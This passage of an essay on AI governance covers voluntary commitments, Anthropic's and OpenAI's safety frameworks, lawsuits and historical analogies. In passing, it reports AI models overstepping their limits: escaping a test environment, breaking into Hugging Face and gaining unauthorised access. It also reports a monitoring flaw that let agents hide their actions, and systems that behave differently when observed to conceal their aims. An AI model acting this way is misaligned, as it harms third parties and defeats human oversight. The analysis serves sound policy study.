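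Yahaba has gone further than most places by making the method part of its planning procedure, and in 2018 its mayor declared it a "Future Design" town, after Saijo's name for the approach. Supporters also point out that the town raised its water charges to pay for renewing old pipes, the kind of costly decision the method is meant to encourage. However, Yahaba had a long tradition of involving residents in planning its water supply, and that might have persuaded them to pay without asking anyone to imagine 2050. To separate the two explanations, several towns could hold equally long workshops, choose at random which ones use imaginary future generations, and compare what their councils then spend on pipes.

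## AI commitments so far: what was written and what was done

Researchers studying AI commitments have to compare what companies wrote with what the companies did. They can't choose at random which companies promise to be careful, the way they could randomly assign towns like Yahaba to different workshops. The record covers only a few years and mostly concerns voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company or state to keep. Few of the texts mention future generations.

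### Which AI texts mention future generations

The clearest example is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021. Its preamble refers to UNESCO's 1997 declaration on future generations, and one of its objectives is "to safeguard the interests of present and future generations". The phrase is part of a long list that also includes human rights, biodiversity and cultural diversity. States are to apply the text "on a voluntary basis", so it is no more binding than the UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations.

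The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further and opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius. The treaty doesn't mention future generations. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. In the copy circulated by the Council of the European Union, states must set up independent oversight, report within two years of joining on what they have done, and consider whether to ban some uses of AI. They face no fine or trade penalty if they fall short.

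Other texts are about harm to people alive at the time. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to a billion dollars of damage.

The absence of the phrase "future generations" from AI commitments may not matter much. The Montreal Protocol doesn't mention future generations either, and it served those generations better than the whaling convention, which does. Preventing a disaster that would kill a large part of humanity also protects everyone who would have descended from the victims. But because AI commitments leave the phrase out, they can't show whether it changes conduct. They are a better test of whether developers keep promises about large, uncertain dangers when keeping them is expensive.

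### An ethics code and a scorecard

In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers what they would do in eleven short stories involving ethical choices. They told some participants to consider the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing. Those participants' answers did not differ detectably from the control group's. The choices were imaginary and the participants saw the code only briefly, so we can learn little from the experiment about a company that pays staff to apply a code every day.

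In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limits. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For each company and indicator, two of them separately looked for proof in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the others. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%) and Apple met four (13%). The average across companies was 53%.

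Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing safety information with the government.

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. The average for labelling AI-made pictures and sound was 92%, but half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, so they met the commitment without doing anything. Excluding that commitment lowers the overall average to about 47%. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway.

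The low scores also need careful interpretation. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing publicly about it scores zero, and secrecy may be part of that protection. The companies had promised public reports on only some of the subjects scored. The scores therefore mainly measure what companies disclose, which is closer to text and procedure than to conduct.

The scores also can't show what the promises changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, which the White House had not asked for, partly to show which actions the commitments led to.

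### Twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

The next promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined later. They also promised to stop work on models whose risks were extreme. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed that promise but said governments would have to back it up with regulation.

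A framework of this kind consists mostly of if-then rules. If tests show that a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it, or in some cases before training it further. The companies had set themselves a deadline of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and proposed the idea of such policies in 2023.

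Another page, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the companies that had not met their commitments. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit didn't cause those. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards. Some of them might have followed the leaders without a summit, but a public promise with a deadline is a plausible reason for so many to publish within two years, so the summit probably did affect what companies put in writing.

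Fewer signatories wrote the promise to halt into their own policies. By METR's count, nine of the 12 frameworks contained conditions for stopping a model's release, and eight contained conditions for stopping its development. Only eight of the 20 signatories therefore had a written rule for halting development, and one of them, Anthropic, removed its rule two months later.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI, gave no company an overall grade above C+ in its December 2025 index, and none above D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. These grades are the opinions of an expert panel, so they are more open to dispute than a count of published documents.

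### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would stop developing and releasing more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place first.

Anthropic (2026) writes that its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, to meet its own standard, which it activated in May 2025. It adds that the cost was reasonable and that other companies have since introduced similar filters. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own promises, and it might have built filters anyway to avoid a scandal. But the company did build a safeguard that its policy had specified in advance.

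The promise to pause lasted until February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced it. The table lists the main changes described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI policy research group.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | Recommendation to the whole industry |
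| AI that speeds up AI research | Show that risks are acceptable | Pursue goals in a published roadmap |
| Regular reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |

Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had. It gave several reasons for dropping the larger promises. It said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company couldn't achieve the highest levels of security. It also argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a shorter explanation from the company, which cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

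Downs and colleagues described this problem for treaties. The promise was shallow while models were weak, because Anthropic had no incentive to break it. As models improved, the promise became deeper even though its wording stayed the same, and no one could punish Anthropic for withdrawing it.

The promise was less firm than it looked, because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. They already thought it unlikely that the company would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a commitment it would not keep. They also note that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have been expensive. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow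 the company closely believe it broke its word.

I would add nothing to that dispute by choosing a label.

 The evidence on conduct is that the company dropped the rule before it ever had to obey it.

By July 2026, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the policy's fourth revision in under five months. Version 3.0 had raised the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Previously, a model triggered new duties if it could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. From version 3.0, AI had to be able to compress two years of progress into one to trigger them.

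The duties attached to the threshold also became weaker. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had promised an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 only recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" of this kind, though Anthropic's risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

Under version 3.0, crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not "hard commitments", and judges its own progress towards them. An independent reviewer has to examine a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considers it significantly redacted.

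### OpenAI stops training

The most expensive act of restraint so far came from OpenAI. In July 2026, some of its models escaped from their closed environment during a test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a new model it was preparing, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

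OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. The company reported "great cost and delays", but experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost only $4–15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

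In September, a configuration error gave another research model limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI says that the August pause put into action its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. Several other things could explain it:

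- The break-in was embarrassing and exposed the company to lawsuits, and its own networks were at risk too.
- Safety staff were leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have gone without a pause.
- OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public, and investors might prefer a short delay to another accident.

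The timing helps separate these explanations. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI stopped the runs before it had reached any conclusion about Astra, so the written threshold can't have caused that decision. But once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. That change is the best evidence that the framework itself affected a decision.

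Anthropic is a rough comparison. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI paused while it still had a rule about halting development, whereas Anthropic had dropped its rule and did not pause. With only two companies this proves little, especially as OpenAI's accident was more serious.

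It is also unclear how well the pauses worked. During a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework, so the rule it applied in August may not bind it next time.

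### Where promises became law

California has turned the promise to publish a framework into a legal duty. Under SB 53, as METR quotes it, large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but a court case would also expose internal documents.

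The law holds a company to rules that the company itself writes, which gives it a reason to write undemanding ones. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and keeps its more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy, so the compliance document is the one that shows what the company must do.

The European Union's AI Act sets firmer limits. A code of practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply. Those who sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. The European Commission can fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

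But legislators can also postpone the duties they create. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them. This happened even though the rules mostly protect people now alive, who can vote and complain.

The voluntary frameworks probably made the laws easier to pass. Anthropic says that one aim of its policy was to encourage such rules, and Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This fits both the persuasion view, in which vague promises gradually become precise duties, and the idea that companies prefer laws that require what they already do.

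### Warnings used against the people who gave them

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Elon Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction".

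Florida's attorney general had tried something similar in September, with a motion to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval. The motion quotes the company's chief scientist, one of its board members and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. Altman had just told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. OpenAI replied that it had already paused, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the motion was still pending in November.

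Elster's point about hypocrisy applies here, with a court as the audience. A company can hardly tell a judge that a danger is far-fetched after its chief executive has estimated how likely it is. But a warning doesn't commit the company to act, and neither case relies on a duty to future generations. The San Francisco plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. To show that they have been harmed themselves, they say they had to divert money and staff from other work. A judge could accept every quotation and still find that this law doesn't allow a court to halt an industry.

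The lawsuits may affect what companies say before they affect what companies build. Lawyers who see an executive's warning quoted in a complaint have good reason to recommend silence. If executives followed that advice, the public would learn less about the risks, and a legal duty to report dangers, like the one in SB 53, would matter more.

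## How far future-generation norms could be spread for AI safety

The lawsuits against AI companies are about harm to people alive now. Some scholars want AI covered by the constitutions, public offices and treaties that already mention future generations. Others think the danger to living people is reason enough to act, so appealing to the unborn adds little. Norms about future generations have also tended to take decades to affect decisions, and if the most worried forecasters about AI are right, there is not that much time.

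### Writing AI into the existing norms

Governments that want to extend future-generation norms to AI could build on existing laws and institutions. Germany's parliament could add dangerous technologies to Article 20a, the constitution's clause on future generations. Finland's Committee for the Future already studies new technologies.

John and MacAskill (2021), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose more ambitious changes. As longtermists, they hold that improving the distant future is tremendously important morally because most of the people we can affect have yet to be born. Their proposals are about long-term policy in general, but most would be easy to adapt to AI.

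One proposal is a research institute inside government that would choose its own topics and report regularly on long-term trends. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, does something similar for AI by testing advanced models, though mostly for dangers to people now alive. Another proposal is a "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years on a good salary and advise the government on behalf of future generations.

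John and MacAskill also support posterity impact statements, and would require one for any bill with significant effects beyond the next few years. For example, a minister who wanted AI systems to run the electricity grid would have to explain what might go wrong in 2060. In a stricter version, the bill's sponsors would pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expect it to cause. That would make carelessness expensive, but the premium would be hard to set for AI because experts' estimates of the danger differ widely.

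John and MacAskill's most radical idea is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations, which would have to approve every law. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. They call this speculative and suggest it for the coming decades and centuries. They cite the commissioners in Israel and Hungary as signs that bodies with such decisive powers do not yet survive a change of government.

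That leaves the milder reforms, which have little power to stop a company from training a dangerous model. They can also be abolished. The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress from 1972 until Congress closed it in 1995. It produced about 750 studies, and in a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports somewhere between useful and very useful.

Martinez and Winter (2022), in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. About three-quarters agreed that the law has feasible, predictable ways to influence the world more than a century from now. The respondents thought the law should protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as it does now, or roughly as much as they thought it already protects living people. More than 1,000 American adults gave similar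 answers about how much protection the law should offer.

The academics were least confident about AI. The Environmental Law Institute's review of the survey reports that 56% saw workable legal ways to influence the long-term future through AI, compared with 84% for climate change and 65% for engineered diseases. About half saw a reasonable legal basis for letting people who will live more than a century from now sue.

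Martinez and Winter conclude that protecting the far future has a democratic mandate. But their respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and in the experiments described earlier, people supported future generations more readily than they made sacrifices for them. The academics surveyed also answered before ChatGPT appeared, so their doubts about AI may have grown or weakened since.

Pinto e Netto objects that "future generations" is too vague a category for a court to say who holds the rights or what they cover. This problem is harder for AI because judges have no equivalent of the fixed total of carbon emissions that Germany's Constitutional Court could reason from. A court asked to protect people in 2126 from a new model would first have to decide how much risk is too much, and it could not find that threshold in the clause or the science.

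### Protecting the living may be reason enough

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations do not matter. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

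They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would lower the risk of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Since a disaster would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. American regulators routinely put a money value on small reductions in risk, and the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life saved. The benefit is therefore

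0.00055 × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit at 7% a year, as if all of it arrived at the end of the decade. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

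Most of these choices are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to accept that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one of every thousand. On their least favourable assumptions, the package breaks even for living Americans if it lowers the risk by about 0.08 points, which leaves little margin if one in a thousand is optimistic.

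For AI, the margin is much wider. Nearly all of the itemised cost is for pandemics, and AI safety research and governance account for at most $10 billion. On the same assumptions, that money would pay for itself among living Americans if it lowered the risk by one part in about 50,000.

But the $10 billion pays for research and policy work, not for the cost of holding AI back, which might include delayed medicines and lost income. If a long pause in AI development cost Americans $2 trillion, then on the cautious assumptions it would have to lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile, or nearly 0.4 if we count only people now alive. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% estimate could easily believe a pause would do that. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller could not, because the total risk would then be only 0.1%.

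Shulman and Thornley avoid the longtermist argument because it sets no obvious limit on spending. *The Moral Case for Long-term Thinking*, a chapter in the same book as John and MacAskill's proposals, estimates that 100 trillion people may live in the future. If £1 billion of grants cut the chance of a ruinous AI outcome by 0.001%, they would save the equivalent of a billion lives at £1 each. A government that valued each life at $7 million could justify spending dozens of times the world's yearly income on the same reduction. No electorate would tolerate that, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should promise not to ask for it.

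However, a calculation based on living people's interests undervalues protection against later harm. If the $1.27 trillion benefit arrived in a hundred years instead of ten, it would be worth about $1.5 billion today at a discount rate of 7%, and none of it would go to anyone now alive. Some harm from AI could come that late. *The Moral Case for Long-term Thinking* warns that AI systems may come to make important decisions for governments and, because people can copy their code, last indefinitely. If the aims of such systems were slightly wrong, living people might hardly notice, but later generations could be stuck with the systems.

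Shulman and Thornley deal with this partly by counting what citizens would pay for moral reasons. They discuss refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, which would do little for most people alive now. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Future-generation norms could help by raising that average. In one survey Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people thought human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and 50% did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. This doesn't show that those people would pay more to prevent it.

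If Shulman and Thornley are right, governments are failing to buy protection that would benefit their own voters, so lack of concern for the unborn can't be the whole explanation. Most voters know little about the risks, and anyone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden for a tiny share of the benefit. A constitutional clause about future generations would not remove either obstacle.

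### Decades or months

The norms discussed earlier took very different lengths of time to go from a first step to a substantial change in what governments did.

| | First step | Later change | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage | Seneca Falls convention in New York State calls for it, 1848 | About twenty states have adopted it, 1930 | 82 |
| Nuclear waste in Finland | Government sets a timetable, 1983 | Trial run of the repository, 2024 | 41 |
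| Whaling | Convention, 1946 | Vote for a moratorium, 1982 | 36 |
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Agreement to end use of the main chemicals, 1990 | 5 |
| Land mines | International campaign begins, 1992 | Treaty banning them, 1997 | 5 |

Norms that name future generations have been among the slowest to spread. States accepted a responsibility to future generations at Stockholm in 1972, but until recently the legal recognition of those generations "lacked general and consistent judicial endorsement", according to *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance*.

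Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that unless somebody deliberately slows AI down, it will probably become so capable in 2027 that a company developing it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast, mostly because of help from AI. They want the whole industry to pause and governments then to make an international agreement.

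On that schedule, a constitutional amendment proposed today would probably come too late. Other forecasters expect a longer wait, though for some it is only slightly longer. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Forecasts of a much longer wait tend to be older. In a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. That would leave 33 years, almost as long as the whaling commission needed.

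Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. But a forecaster who misjudged the pace over those 18 months could still be right that the last steps will be hard.

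Lifland and Halstead's group, the AI Futures Project, has also changed its dates repeatedly. Its December 2025 model put AI that can do nearly all of a software developer's work in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its leading forecasters had moved the first milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update brought the forecasts forward again. A government can't plan around a date that moves by years within twelve months, and thezvi sensibly rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if AI takes longer.

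The timing argument is therefore strong against relying on constitutional clauses or new houses of parliament for protection over the next two years, but weaker against agreements like the one on ozone. Even five years may be too long for AI, but we can check whether the reasons governments agreed quickly on ozone also apply to AI.

### How AI compares with ozone

Only a small number of firms made CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Training the most capable AI models also takes so much money and computing power that perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can come close to the frontier. But some developers publish their models' weights, and the best of these open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy such a model and train it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Theft could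 also give more actors access to capable models. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains the kind of AI researcher they describe, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. There are therefore few enough actors for a rule about training the largest models, but too many for a rule about how people use models already released.

Competition makes even a dozen companies hard to coordinate. Shulman and Thornley point out that the companies most likely to release a dangerous system are those that most underestimate the danger. A norm that persuades nine careful developers can still fail because a tenth sincerely believes there is no danger.

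Breaches of the ozone treaty eventually show up in the atmosphere, as the rise in CFC-11 did in 2018. A large data centre is visible from space and draws as much electricity as a city, so a government could hardly hide one. But satellites can't show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing only because the company let it see internal data. Engineers have proposed inspecting data centres and making chips that record how they are used, but no international agreement yet relies on either. The AI could also mislead an inspector. Shulman and Thornley cite systems that behaved differently when observed, and warn that a more capable one might perform well in training to conceal its real aims.

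Penalties are weaker still. California and the European Union can fine developers, but no treaty uses trade restrictions to penalise countries that tolerate dangerous AI, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. Outside trade and finance, treaties with sanctions have tended to work better than those without. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which shows that controlling supply can put pressure on a country. But it does so mainly to stay ahead, and such restrictions give a country no reason to be careful if it expects to face them anyway.

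Companies that make DNA to order pose a similar problem. Many check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, but the standards are voluntary, and some firms ignore them. The legal scholar Ayelet Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, recalls that in 2024 researchers at MIT showed how easy it was to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. She notes that the system is only as secure as its least regulated country. She suggests that if a treaty proves impossible, large economies should open their markets, public contracts and research funds only to firms that screen their orders. Governments could do the same with AI, since they are large customers and developers want access to American and European users.

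AI developers can give up some dangerous abilities with little lost revenue. For example, a developer can leave texts about deadly pathogens out of the training data and still sell a model that writes good software. General problem-solving is much harder to give up, because the skill that lets a model speed up AI research is also what customers pay for. An AI company that gave up its most capable models would lose many of its customers to a rival, whereas DuPont could give up CFCs and keep its customers by selling them substitutes.

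Of these conditions, AI safety best meets the last, that people alive today benefit. If Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, most of the gain from preventing a disaster in the next decade would go to people who can already vote or whose parents can. In this respect, AI safety is more like ozone than nuclear waste. Unfortunately, the same voters would enjoy the medicines and higher incomes that faster AI might bring, and these are easier to picture than a disaster that does not happen.

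### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves faster than states have. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. DNA that combines genetic material from different organisms is called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with it, and nobody is known to have broken the pause.

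The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume. The riskier the experiment, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers were not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

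The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Martin Cline, a blood specialist in Los Angeles, lost federal funding and resigned as head of his division after he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the approval he needed at home. By then the NIH had begun to relax the guidelines, because years of experiments had produced no sign of the feared harm.

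Most of these scientists lost little by holding back. They gave up a few months of certain experiments, knew that their rivals were waiting too, and could do other research in the meantime. Holding back became harder once money was at stake. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a new company, used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines restricted much less, and made the insulin first.

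The norm also did not reach people who worked in secret. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while it was setting up a hidden programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda. They had also left out the ethics of altering human genes, so Asilomar was mainly about the safety of people then alive and is little evidence of whether concern for later generations can restrain anyone.

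### The edited babies of 2018

The norm against heritable genome editing is a better test because it is partly about people not yet born. Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to the resulting child's descendants, none of whom agreed to them. A 1997 European convention forbids such changes, and nearly thirty countries have joined it. After the invention of CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, scientists at a 2015 summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

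In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third gene-edited child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited this work but carried no criminal penalties. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had told him they disapproved, but none stopped him or warned the public.

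Scientists around the world quickly condemned the experiment, his university dismissed him, and at the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he did not go ahead. By 2020 about seventy countries banned the practice and none expressly allowed it. No other birth of an edited child became known in the following years.

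The breach shows how little the norm could do by itself against someone who expected to become famous. It also helped turn the norm into criminal law in China, as the persuasion view would predict for a rule that people already took seriously. But the norm has been fairly easy to keep. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, and the twins' father could have avoided passing on HIV through routine sperm washing. Few patients needed embryo editing, and few companies could make money from it. That may be changing, since American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025.

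AI restraint would also have to be more reliable. One scientist broke the norm on genome editing and three children live with the consequences, which is serious for them but did not put anyone else in danger. Suppose that ten AI developers each have a 2% chance per year of breaking a rule against training some especially dangerous kind of model. The chance that at least one of them does so within five years is

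1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A norm that each developer keeps 98% of the time would fail if a single breach could be catastrophic, although that rate of compliance would be a great success in most fields. Punishing the culprit afterwards, as China did, would not help.

In both cases restraint held best where scientists gave up little and somebody controlled what they needed, such as grants, laboratories or medical licences. AI companies pay for their own research with revenue and investors' money, so no funding agency can restrain them as the NIH restrained recombinant DNA research. The nearest equivalents are the few firms that make advanced chips and the governments that decide where those chips may go. Those governments could agree to pause one narrow activity for a short time, such as letting AI systems run AI research without human supervision. They could do this without first agreeing about the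 rights of people in 2126, as long as each could check that the others were complying.
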